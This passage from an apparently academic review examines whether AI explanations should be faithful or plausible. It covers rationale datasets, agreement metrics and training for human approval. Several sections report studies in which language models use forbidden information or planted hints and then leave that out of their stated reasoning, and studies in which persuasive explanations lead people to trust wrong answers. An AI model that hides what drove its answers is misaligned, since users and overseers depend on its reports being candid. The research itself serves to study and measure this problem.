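This doesn't fully solve the Iran problem. If the predictor would also answer "negative" on seeing "disappointed" alone, that highlight passes the check even though it omits "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many highlights can pass, some of them trivial, and suggest choosing ones that explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. In one test, a model had misclassified a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. The model classified the story correctly without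 its headline, but adding just the word "Siemens" changed the answer. This tells a developer much more than a list of technical-sounding words would.

Readers can misunderstand even simple highlights. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences each, with every word shaded according to its supposed importance. Participants rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so the shading was the only information about importance. Yet the ratings also depended on factors such as the word's length and its position in the sentence. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. An entirely accurate attribution can therefore leave a false impression, but the remedy here was a clearer display rather than more believable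 content.

### Why Jacovi and Goldberg still reject plausibility as a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg reject the view that explanations should be plausible, even though Trojan explanations usually look strange. They regard plausibility as a goal of people who explain a decision in order to persuade others that it was right. Users of an AI model, however, want to understand its decision, whether or not it was right. Training the model to be convincing conflicts with that aim, and when the model is wrong, a convincing explanation makes its mistake more like a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call pursuing plausibility "an ethical issue". In their Iran example, the selector hid the real cause because its developers had trained it on reasons that people find acceptable.

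Instead, they want users to understand the steps the model took and then judge whether those steps are sensible. Users who learn that the model based its decision on "Iran" will find the explanation implausible, but it will have succeeded because it let them judge the model's reasoning.

Both researchers later gave more weight to the reader's understanding. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, call an explanation successful if it gives someone a *coherent* mental model, one that further observations of the AI don't contradict. They treat faithfulness as "useful but not necessary" for this. They also argue that people fill gaps in an explanation with guesses based on human behaviour. For example, a self-driving car misreads a speed limit sign because of debris on its camera, speeds, and later hits a wall. Someone told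 only that the car was speeding may think it ignored the limit.

However, coherence is a risky replacement for faithfulness. If a user believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 when it adds, no correct sum will contradict that belief. Jacovi and colleagues accept some uncertainty because people often can't check explanations against the truth, and they leave it to society or regulators to decide how long to search for contradictions. Researchers who can look inside the model can check explanations against what they find there.

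### Does the right balance depend on the use?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that healthcare, finance and law need faithful explanations, while storytelling, education and creative work need plausible ones. In their medical example, a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The doctor finds this reasonable and accepts the prediction, but the model had used the day of the week of the appointment. A faithful explanation would have sounded absurd, so the doctor could have noticed the problem.

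Agarwal and colleagues give an example from education in which a student asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, but saying so would teach the student nothing. They think the model should give a plausible explanation, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

The student, though, wants an explanation of factorials, while the doctor wants an explanation of the model. The multiplication helps the student because it is correct mathematics, whether or not the model used it. A convincing but invalid proof would do harm in a classroom too. "I memorised it" is also a plausible explanation. The example therefore shows that people don't always need an explanation of the model, but not that they sometimes need plausibility instead of accuracy.

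*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) gives a better account of how explanations can vary with their use. It holds that an explanation must always be true of what it explains, but in low-stakes settings it can leave out more detail and need less checking. A teacher can therefore simplify as long as the explanation doesn't mislead. A clinical explanation needs more detail and more checking.

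### Self-explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest another use for explanations of doubtful faithfulness. People could treat a language model's self-explanation as an argument to weigh rather than as a report of how the model reached its answer. In medicine, for example, the model would set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could also act as "advocates" for different views, so people consider more possibilities before deciding.

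Suppose a model points to a shadow on a lung scan. The doctor can check the scan, and if the shadow is there, it is evidence regardless of what made the model mention it, so faithfulness matters less here. This seems to conflict with the researchers' own view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, unless "act on" means relying on the model's verdict rather than on evidence the doctor has checked.

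The proposal works less well when readers can't check the claims or don't know what the model has left out. It also requires people to resist a well-written argument for a wrong answer, which participants in the false-trust study found difficult. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that text resembling careful deliberation can raise trust without justifying it. Herrewijnen and colleagues present no experiment of their own, but they propose measuring whether such explanations help people make better decisions.

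A rejected loan applicant would also need more than a good argument for the refusal, because that argument might have played no part in the decision.

### The case against scoring explanations for plausibility

Weina Jin and colleagues make the most sustained case against plausibility in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where XAI stands for explainable AI. They cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Plausibility was the most common criterion among the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, and 68 of them scored it. An earlier version, *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, called evaluating explanations for plausibility "sometimes harmful, and always ineffective".

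First, they argue that people can understand an implausible explanation. If a heatmap for a photograph of a bee highlights part of a flower, viewers may not know what it means. A caption saying that the model relied on the flower makes the explanation clear, even though a flower is a bad reason to call something a bee. Second, they agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that a plausibility score can't measure faithfulness.

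Plausible explanations do harm when they persuade people to accept wrong answers. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans, first alone and then with an AI's answer and heatmap. The doctors rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it didn't. This is consistent with plausible explanations persuading people, but doctors who already agreed with the AI may also have rated its heatmap more generously.

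A second analysis covered 16 explanation methods, and those with higher average plausibility also had more misleading explanations. This is unsurprising, because a method that makes all its explanations more plausible also makes its explanations for wrong answers more plausible. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern would hold among equally faithful methods.

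Their mathematical argument is stronger. Suppose a doctor accepts the AI's answer with probability *q* and otherwise decides alone. If plausibility has nothing to do with whether the AI is right, then

team accuracy = *q* × (AI's accuracy) + (1 − *q*) × (doctor's accuracy).

This average can never exceed the better of the two. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time and *q* = 0.7, the team is right 87% of the time, and the doctor would do better to accept every answer. Now suppose the doctor accepts 95% of the AI's right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. If the doctor's own accuracy is 80% whether the AI is right or wrong, the team reaches about 94%. Explanations can therefore help a team beat both its members only if they make people more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. Real doctors may combine the AI's opinion with their own in more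 complicated ways, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

"Always ineffective" is too strong, and the later version concedes that plausible explanations can help understanding and that training a model for plausibility may improve the model itself. It also accepts plausibility as a means to an end if explanations of right answers look more plausible than explanations of wrong ones. But Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong, would meet that standard very well. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring faithfulness.

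### Property, condition or motive

Much of this dispute arises because researchers treat plausibility as three different things. Some treat it as a property of a good explanation. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it the most fundamental property, necessary for every purpose, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the properties an explanation should have. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a scoring guide, lets graders mark an explanation down for implausible evidence, but notes that this might encourage deception.

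As a general rule, this view fails whenever the model is at fault, as it was when the word "Tuesday" decided how it classified a film review. Plausibility also cannot replace a test of faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments on models that could take misleading shortcuts, in which training improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their fidelity.

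Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that it can't be intelligible without being plausible. Their example of an implausible explanation is that a model judged a student to be disengaged because the student did well on a problem. But anyone can understand that explanation, which is why it sounds wrong. Pinto and Paquette also say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, and nobody could use it as evidence without understanding it. Familiar reasons may be easier to follow, but people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible.

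Jacovi and Goldberg's view of plausibility as a motive best explains the danger of training a system to convince people. It fits less well with methods such as LIME, which are not optimized to make people believe the result. Their explanations can still be plausible because the model relied on sensible words. For these methods, plausibility only describes how readers react. Developers can measure that reaction to find out whom an explanation might mislead, without trying to make the explanation more convincing.

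## Does agreement with human rationales say anything about faithfulness?

Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely an explanation matches human rationales, rather than by asking people whether it is convincing. They have people mark the words that justify an answer, then score how much those words overlap with the ones the explanation identifies as important to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule excludes this score as a test of faithfulness, but the score could still be indirect evidence. A model that answers well may have to rely on much the same words as a careful reader. If so, an explanation that picks out other words is probably wrong.

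### How people marked the words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with human rationales, for tasks such as classifying film reviews and checking claims against evidence. The annotators had marked enough text to justify each label, but not always all the text that supported it. A model could therefore lose points for highlighting good evidence that the annotators had skipped, so DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in parts of some datasets.

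Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures make agreement look somewhat stronger than it is, because on three datasets each annotator was compared with a majority vote that included their own. The highest figure also comes from only 24 documents. Doctors were hired to annotate the reports of medical trials and were expected to agree, but their agreement was not checked.

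One of the seven datasets, *e-SNLI* (2018), consists of pairs of sentences. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were told whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They highlighted the words they considered essential to this relation, then wrote an explanation. If the relation was "neither", the instructions let them highlight words only in the second sentence, although the judgement depends on both. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, workers also had to concentrate on parts of the first sentence that the second did not repeat. A model might well use the words that these rules excluded.

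For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues collected about 20,000 social media posts and had three workers label each one as hate speech, offensive or normal. If the majority label was hate speech or offensive, two or three workers highlighted words that justified it, usually five or six per post. The researchers could not always get the original workers to do the highlighting, so some people may have been justifying a label they would not have chosen.

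### Scoring the overlap

Suppose people marked words 3 to 6 of an eight-word sentence, and the model's explanation marks words 5 to 7. Both include words 5 and 6. *Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the number of shared words by the number that either side marked:

IoU = 2 / 5 = 0.4.

ERASER counts a match only if the IoU is above 0.5, so this explanation fails. *Token F1* instead combines precision, the share of the model's words that people also marked (2/3), with recall, the share of people's words that the model found (2/4):

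F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.57.

Some explanations score every word instead of selecting a few. Researchers then rank the words by score and calculate precision and recall after each word in the ranking. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) is high if the words that people marked come near the top. Suppose people marked words 3 to 6, and the model's ranking begins with words 5, 6, 7, 4 and 3. The marked words are in places 1, 2, 4 and 5, where precision is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8. The average of these, a common way to estimate the area, is 0.89. The same explanation can therefore do badly on one measure and well on another.

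### When people disagree about the reasons

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated an average IoU of 0.35 between pairs of HateXplain's own annotators, which is too low to count as a match under ERASER's threshold.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. In one post attacking supporters of immigration, all three annotators marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only one marked "idiot". That annotator called the post offensive, while the other two called it hate speech. The different highlights reflect different judgements, and a majority vote would drop "idiot" from the reference. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a single reference rationale reduces valid perspectives to one standard and doesn't account for the judge's expertise.

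Researchers can also remove disagreement while collecting the data. *X-MuTeST* (2026), another hate-speech dataset, found agreement too low, gave the annotators more guidance and had them annotate the posts again. Agreement rose, which could mean that the annotators made fewer mistakes or that they learned to follow the same convention.

Even the labels that the rationales justify can be doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts where a model disagreed with the original label, and judged the label problematic in 335 of them. Because they reviewed only disagreements, this does not give an error rate for the whole dataset.

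Muscato and colleagues suggest keeping the variation between annotators, for instance by giving a word a value of 0.67 if two of three marked it. This represents what people think more fairly, but even a perfect record of everyone's reasons would contain no information about the model.

### Do the two scores rise together?

Several studies have measured agreement and faithfulness on the same models. DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words: attention weights, the output's sensitivity to each word, and LIME. On film reviews, attention agreed most with the human rationales and LIME least. But removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence the most, and removing attention's lowered it the least. The two rankings were also reversed on two other datasets. On e-SNLI, however, LIME did best on both agreement and faithfulness.

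Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, covering three kinds of network, three tasks and six explanation techniques. To test faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring words 10% at a time and tracked how well the network still performed. The table shows the technique that agreed best with human rationales on BERT. This technique multiplies the numbers that represent each word inside the network by the output's sensitivity to them. Agreement is measured by average precision, as in the example above. In the last two columns, a lower number means performance fell faster, which suggests a more faithful explanation.

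| Task | Agreement with people | Agreement of random scores | Performance under masking | Performance under random masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.62 | 0.30 | 37 | 56 |
| Film reviews | 0.19 | 0.08 | 50 | 49 |
| Tweets | 0.77 | 0.57 | 37 | 56 |

On film reviews, the technique agreed with people more than twice as well as random scores did, but it was no more faithful than random scores. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that agreement and faithfulness are separate properties. On BERT, however, the techniques that agreed best with people also tended to be more faithful, possibly only because a technique that produces mostly noise does badly on any test.

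Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, extended the comparison to language models. They found the important words either by asking a model to list them or by calculating them from its internals, then masked those words and counted how often the model's answer changed. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after further training on each task. The second task was to identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

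| Source of the words | Sentence pairs: F1 with people | Sentence pairs: answers changed | Biographies: F1 with people | Biographies: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own list | 0.30 | 22% | 0.60 | 16% |
| Input × gradient | 0.49 | 46% | 0.47 | 19% |
| Attention weights | 0.29 | 30% | 0.30 | 11% |
| Random words | 0.27 | 28% | 0.22 | 1% |
| People's rationales | – | 51% | – | 22% |

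On sentence pairs, input × gradient, the technique from the previous table, did best on both measures. On biographies, the model's own list agreed much better with people, but masking it changed slightly fewer answers. With only about 100 biographies, the difference in changed answers was about three. The two measures differed more clearly for Mistral-7B on biographies. Its own list and the input × gradient list agreed with people about equally well (0.45), but masking its own list changed 9% of answers, while masking the input × gradient list changed 17%. This difference may be partly because models sometimes list too few words, or words that are not in the text.

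Before the extra training, Llama-2-7B was right on only 38% of sentence pairs, close to guessing among three answers. When asked for the important words, it still gave lists that matched people's with an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for random words. Yet masking every word of the input changed none of its answers, so they apparently did not depend on the words it listed.

Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement on explanations of the correct label, but faithfulness on explanations of the label the model had chosen. This complicates the comparison, because when a model is usually wrong, the two measures mostly cover explanations of different answers. The comparison is fairer after the extra training, when the models were much more accurate.

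### Training models to match human rationales

In *explanation-guided learning*, developers use human rationales during training. The classic version minimises

prediction error + λ × (mismatch between the model's explanation and the human rationale),

where λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The hope is that a model trained to point at the right evidence will also use it. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that this kind of training can, to some extent, make attention weights resemble human rationales without reducing accuracy.

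Mathew and colleagues trained networks this way on HateXplain. For a recurrent network, the agreement between attention weights and human rationales, measured by AUPRC, rose from 0.64 to 0.84. But removing the five top-scoring words lowered the network's confidence by 0.28 with or without this training, so the explanations became more plausible but no more faithful on this test. For BERT, explained with LIME, agreement fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72, while the loss of confidence rose from 0.44 to 0.50.

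*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tested the method on images with planted shortcuts. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They also added a clue, such as a coloured square in the corner, that matched the garment in up to 95% of the training images. The outline of the garment served as the human rationale.

Penalising some networks when their explanations pointed outside the garment increased the share of the explanation that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers made the clue random, these networks' accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Other networks also trained on copies of the images that showed only the garment. This changed their behaviour more, improving accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, although their explanations gained less in plausibility.

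The study tested faithfulness by altering pixels in order of their supposed importance and checking when the network's answer changed. Faithfulness improved in some settings and declined in others. In one setting with the coloured square, a combination of methods made the network rely more on the garment and its explanations point more to the garment, yet the faithfulness score fell. The researchers suggest that the explanations had shifted more than the network, which still partly used the square. Before this training, an explanation that pointed to the square was faithful even though it looked wrong.

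### When a match is evidence

An explanation's agreement with a human rationale is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations are more likely to agree than unfaithful ones. Suppose faithful explanations of an accurate model match the human rationale 80% of the time, and unfaithful ones 40%. A match then doubles the odds that an explanation is faithful. But if the model uses a shortcut, faithful explanations might match only 10% of the time. If unfaithful ones still match 40% of the time, a match cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were. A tester therefore has to know roughly how the model works before they can interpret a match.

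Sometimes we can tell from the task which words a model must be using. One e-SNLI pair consists of "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing." People marked "Five" and "ten" as the important words, and nothing else in the sentences conflicts. If a model reliably gets such pairs right, it must be comparing the numbers, so a faithful explanation has to include both. When Fayyaz and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B for the important words, it listed "children" and "playing". That explanation would be unfaithful if the model did compare the numbers.

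A single correct answer isn't enough to establish this. A model might predict "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "ten". A tester could change "Five" to "Ten" and see whether the model now predicts that the first sentence implies the second. Even if a model could only have relied on one set of words, it could have used them in several ways. Any faithful highlight of "36+59" has to include both numbers, but it doesn't show whether the model carried the 1.

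Some evidence suggests that accurate models depend on the words people choose. After the extra training, masking the human rationales changed more answers than masking the words chosen by any automatic method in seven of nine comparisons of models and tasks. But nobody can answer the question if "Five" and "ten" are missing, so a method may score well on this test by finding the words that the task needs rather than the words that the model used.

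Agreement is least informative when the model is wrong, because the human rationale justifies a different answer. Mathew and colleagues show a post that people labelled hate speech and BERT labelled only offensive. BERT's explanation highlighted several of the same words as the human rationale, but those words cannot explain why it chose "offensive" instead. Agreement also misleads when the model reaches the right answer through a shortcut, for instance if the film-review program rejected a bad film because of the word "Tuesday".

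*Learning to Explain* (2026) calls agreement with human rationales a more principled measure than tests that remove words, at least for high-stakes uses where people must understand the explanation. It argues that removing words creates unnatural text, that a model may compensate for the missing words, and that nobody has a true answer to check the tests against. These are real weaknesses, but human rationales do not supply the true answer either, because they record why people would choose a label. The paper also trains its explanation program on human rationales, so high agreement partly reflects that training.

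### An experiment that could settle it

For a decisive experiment, researchers would need to know which evidence each model uses. They could train several models on one task, some that could succeed only by using the words people mark, some that could use a planted shortcut instead, and some that could use either. Before looking at any explanations, they would confirm what each model had learned to use by changing the marked words and the shortcut separately in new inputs.

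The researchers would then explain each model with several techniques and add decoys, such as highlights from a program trained to imitate human rationales without access to the model. Several annotators, including experts where the task needs them, would mark the same inputs. The researchers could check, separately for right and wrong answers, whether explanations that agreed more with the annotators' marks were more likely to identify the evidence the model had used.

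*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* already includes some of these elements, such as planted shortcuts and images that show only the garment or only the shortcut. But it compares the typical results of training methods, so it does not show whether agreement with human rationales can identify which of a single model's explanations are faithful. It also proposes training models to give deliberately implausible explanations, to see how much an explanation's appearance can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

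If testers could use agreement with human rationales to identify the faithful explanations even for models with shortcuts, Jacovi and Goldberg's rule would be too strict. If this worked only for the models that had to use the words people mark, testers would have to establish what evidence a model uses before relying on agreement. If the decoys scored as well as the faithful explanations even for those models, a high score would not be evidence that an explanation came from the model at all.

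## Does training explanations for human approval make them less faithful?

Developers can use people's views of a good explanation in training without collecting rationales. For chatbots, they usually show people several responses to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train the model to write more responses of that kind. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers often train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict them and use it to score most responses. Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2024 that making models' explanations more plausible, partly through this kind of training, might make them less faithful, but they did not test this experimentally.

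### How a careful judge can reward a false explanation

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode and writes two candidate explanations. A judge rates "low income" 8 out of 10 and "postcode" 4, because refusing someone over where they live sounds unfair. If the developers keep the higher-rated explanation, they keep the false one. If they train the model on many such choices, it will learn to cite income.

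The judge may have read both explanations carefully. But the reward depends only on

r(application, decision, explanation),

and none of these three things records how the model reached its decision. If the model had really refused the applicant because of low income, the judge would have seen the same text and given the same ratings.

In that case, raters would have favoured the true explanation. Approval and truth therefore rise together when the model decides for reasons that people accept. The same can happen if the judge has other evidence, such as a test showing that a different postcode would have reversed the decision. And if the model writes its reasoning before it decides, training it to write about income might lead it to base its decisions on income, which would make the explanation true.

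Training can make explanations more faithful on average but less faithful for some people. Suppose a model refuses 90 applicants because of income and 10 because of postcode, and before training it names the true reason 80% of the time in both groups, giving 80 true explanations. If training teaches it to say "low income" every time, it will give 90 true explanations, but all 10 people refused because of their postcode will get a false one.

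### An experiment with forbidden information

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this mechanism on two tasks where a model could benefit from information it was told not to use. In one, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answered multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt included a "math book" that contained the solution, along with an instruction not to use the solutions. In the other, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone in a named profession, such as toolmaking, with instructions not to rely on stereotypes.

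To test whether the forbidden information had affected an answer, the researchers ran the model again after replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when it had the forbidden information, and the explanation did not mention that the model had used it. Another language model checked the explanations for such mentions. Its labels matched the researchers' 95% of the time on maths but only 79% on pronouns, so the pronoun results are less reliable.

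The judges were two existing reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. On a sample of maths problems, the larger one gave correct answers lower scores if they included an admission of using the solutions. When the researchers deleted the instruction not to use the solutions, correct answers scored highly with or without an admission. Honesty therefore lowered the model's reward only when it revealed behaviour that the judge penalised, as in the postcode example.

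For training, the model wrote ten responses to each prompt. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to make the response the judge ranked highest more likely and the one it ranked lowest less likely. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations. "Single" means the model always chose the most likely next word, and "majority" means the researchers took the most common answer from 16 varied responses.

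| Training | Maths, single | Maths, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller judge, text only | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller judge, with causal evidence | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger judge, text only | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger judge, with causal evidence | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

When the judges saw only the text, training increased the share of unfaithful explanations by 1 to 11 percentage points in six of eight comparisons. It reduced the share in the other two, both of which used the smaller judge on pronouns.

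These increases may reflect more frequent use of the forbidden information rather than less candour, because the percentages cover all responses. On single maths answers with the larger judge, having the solution improved accuracy by 18 points before training and 24 points after it. The share of responses that admitted using the solution also rose, from 1.6% to 4.3%. The model seems to have copied more, and it still rarely admitted doing so. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed a clearer decline in candour. With the same judge, the accuracy it gained from having the solution grew from 8 points to 26, while admissions fell from 2.8% to 0.5%.

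The researchers also tried choosing the larger judge's favourite of 16 responses, without any training. On maths, accuracy with the solution available rose from 75% to 94%, while admissions of using it fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. This is weak evidence of more hidden copying, because accuracy without the solution rose even more, from 56% to 79%, so having the solution helped less. The pronoun results are stronger evidence of hidden influence. Naming the profession made stereotyped answers 8 points more common in randomly chosen responses and 21 points more common in the judge's favourites, while admissions rose only from 23% to 30%.

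### What changed when the judge saw causal evidence

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the judges some information about the model's process. If the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when it had the forbidden information, they added a sentence to its response admitting that the model had used that information. Training with this evidence produced fewer unfaithful explanations than training on the text alone in all eight comparisons. A simpler version, which does not require knowing the correct answer, added the sentence whenever removing the information changed the answer, and it helped in six of eight comparisons. Adding the sentence to every response did little when the researchers chose among 16 responses, so the benefit came from the evidence and not merely from the wording.

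This did not make the model much more honest about maths. With the larger judge, the advantage from having the solution fell from 24 points to 19, but admissions also fell, from 4.3% to 2.9%. This makes sense because the researchers added the sentence whether or not the model had admitted using the solution, which removed the benefit of hiding it without rewarding the model for admitting it. On pronouns, the model relied less on the profession and admitted using it slightly more often.

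The experiment shows that training with a judge that sees only text can make explanations less faithful. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary chatbot training, because candour conflicted with approval in both tasks and the judges were reward models rather than people. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that is closer to the human case. In that study, training on human feedback led models to write explanations that deceived evaluators who were short of time. But an explanation can deceive people about whether an answer is correct without misdescribing how the model reached it.

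### How often models leave out a decisive hint

Much more evidence comes from tests in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it after changing its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features such as the order of answer options could change models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a model asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence. The model chose option B even after the two options were swapped. It explained that throw-ins are common in football when B meant "plausible", and that midfielders do not usually take them when B meant "implausible".

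*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. Among answers influenced by a hint, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Three ways of identifying acknowledgements in the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 13 percentage points.

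A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Training that rewards the text people see could explain this gap, but so could the fact that final answers are usually shorter and leave out much of the reasoning.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used cues about the user instead of hints about the correct answer. In one scenario, the question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model could see a profile or Slack messages that revealed the user's views. When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, rather than just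 mentioning the preference.

All 15 models said less often that they had tailored an answer to a preference when the cue came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also disclosed tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Asking them to say where each piece of information came from and how it affected the answer did not reliably help. For seven models, it narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in unstated tailoring, measured as a share of all answers. But for four of those seven, this was mainly because unstated tailoring became more common with user messages.

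### What an omission shows about its cause

These tests can show that an explanation left out something that affected the answer, but not that approval training caused the omission, because they don't compare the same model before and after that training. Young found that training method and model family predicted candour better than model size did, but model families differ in many ways besides how much their developers rewarded approval. A general tendency to hide influences is also a poor explanation for Gema and colleagues' results, since how often a model disclosed the same text depended on where the text appeared. They suggest that training may have taught models to treat tool results differently, or that models report the two kinds of source differently.

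Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests that treat omissions as unfaithfulness confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since a short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. In some models, more than half of the flagged explanations counted as faithful under other tests. Models also mentioned hints much more often when allowed more computation at answer time, up to 90% of the time in some settings. In Gema and colleagues' study, more reasoning effort reduced unstated tailoring in OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models but made little difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

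Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of an explanation false, but the omission can still matter if the reader needs that information. An applicant refused because of their postcode would not be satisfied by an accurate account of everything else the model considered. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to check written reasoning separately before presenting it as an explanation, while continuing to use it for communication and monitoring.

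Planted hints also cover only part of the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that each hint tests a single known cue and a behaviour chosen in advance. It cites research by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning without planted cues, for example when a model answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports that explanations sometimes left out an ordinary object in a photograph even when removing it greatly changed the model's answer probabilities.

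### Would human judges notice?

Approval training is more of a concern if people give high ratings to convincing explanations of wrong answers. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against answers to 100 common-sense questions. People then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. An argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other, compared with earlier ratings made without an argument.

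Arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. Right answers still averaged about 3.9 and wrong ones about 2.8, so the arguments narrowed the difference without reversing it. GPT-4o wrote the arguments on request, so they were not explanations of its own mistakes.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found a stronger effect when they designed explanations to make wrong answers credible. More than 200 participants trusted these answers nearly as much as right answers with ordinary explanations. The most effective explanations resembled expert communication, with a neutral tone and evidence such as citations or statistics. People were more vulnerable on harder tasks, and in medicine and business than in maths and law. The study tested what an attacker could do,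 so it does not show that normal training produces such explanations.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found less cause for concern about ordinary explanations. When participants saw only an answer, they accepted about 61% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, they accepted 75% and 58%. The explanation increased acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, the four-point increase for wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

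These studies measure whether people can recognise wrong answers, which is easier than recognising a false account of a model's process. A judge can check the algebra in an explanation but cannot tell from it whether the model copied the answer from the maths book. Better-informed judges would therefore improve accuracy more than faithfulness, unless they also saw evidence about the model's process.

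### Training for both

Developers can include faithfulness in the training objective. In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed UNIREX, which trains a text classifier together with a component that selects the words to show as its reason. It minimises

task error + a × (unfaithfulness) + b × (mismatch with human rationales),

where a and b set how much each part counts. To estimate faithfulness, it checks whether the selected words are enough to support the prediction and whether removing them weakens it. These deletion tests are imperfect, and training can exploit their faults just as it can exploit a human judge's. But they at least make the reward depend on how the classifier behaves.

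Sun describes two newer methods that use highlights of important input to guide written explanations. The explanations are meant to reflect the model's prediction process while being concise and helpful to readers. Their faithfulness depends on the highlights and on whether the model adds unsupported claims when it turns them into prose.

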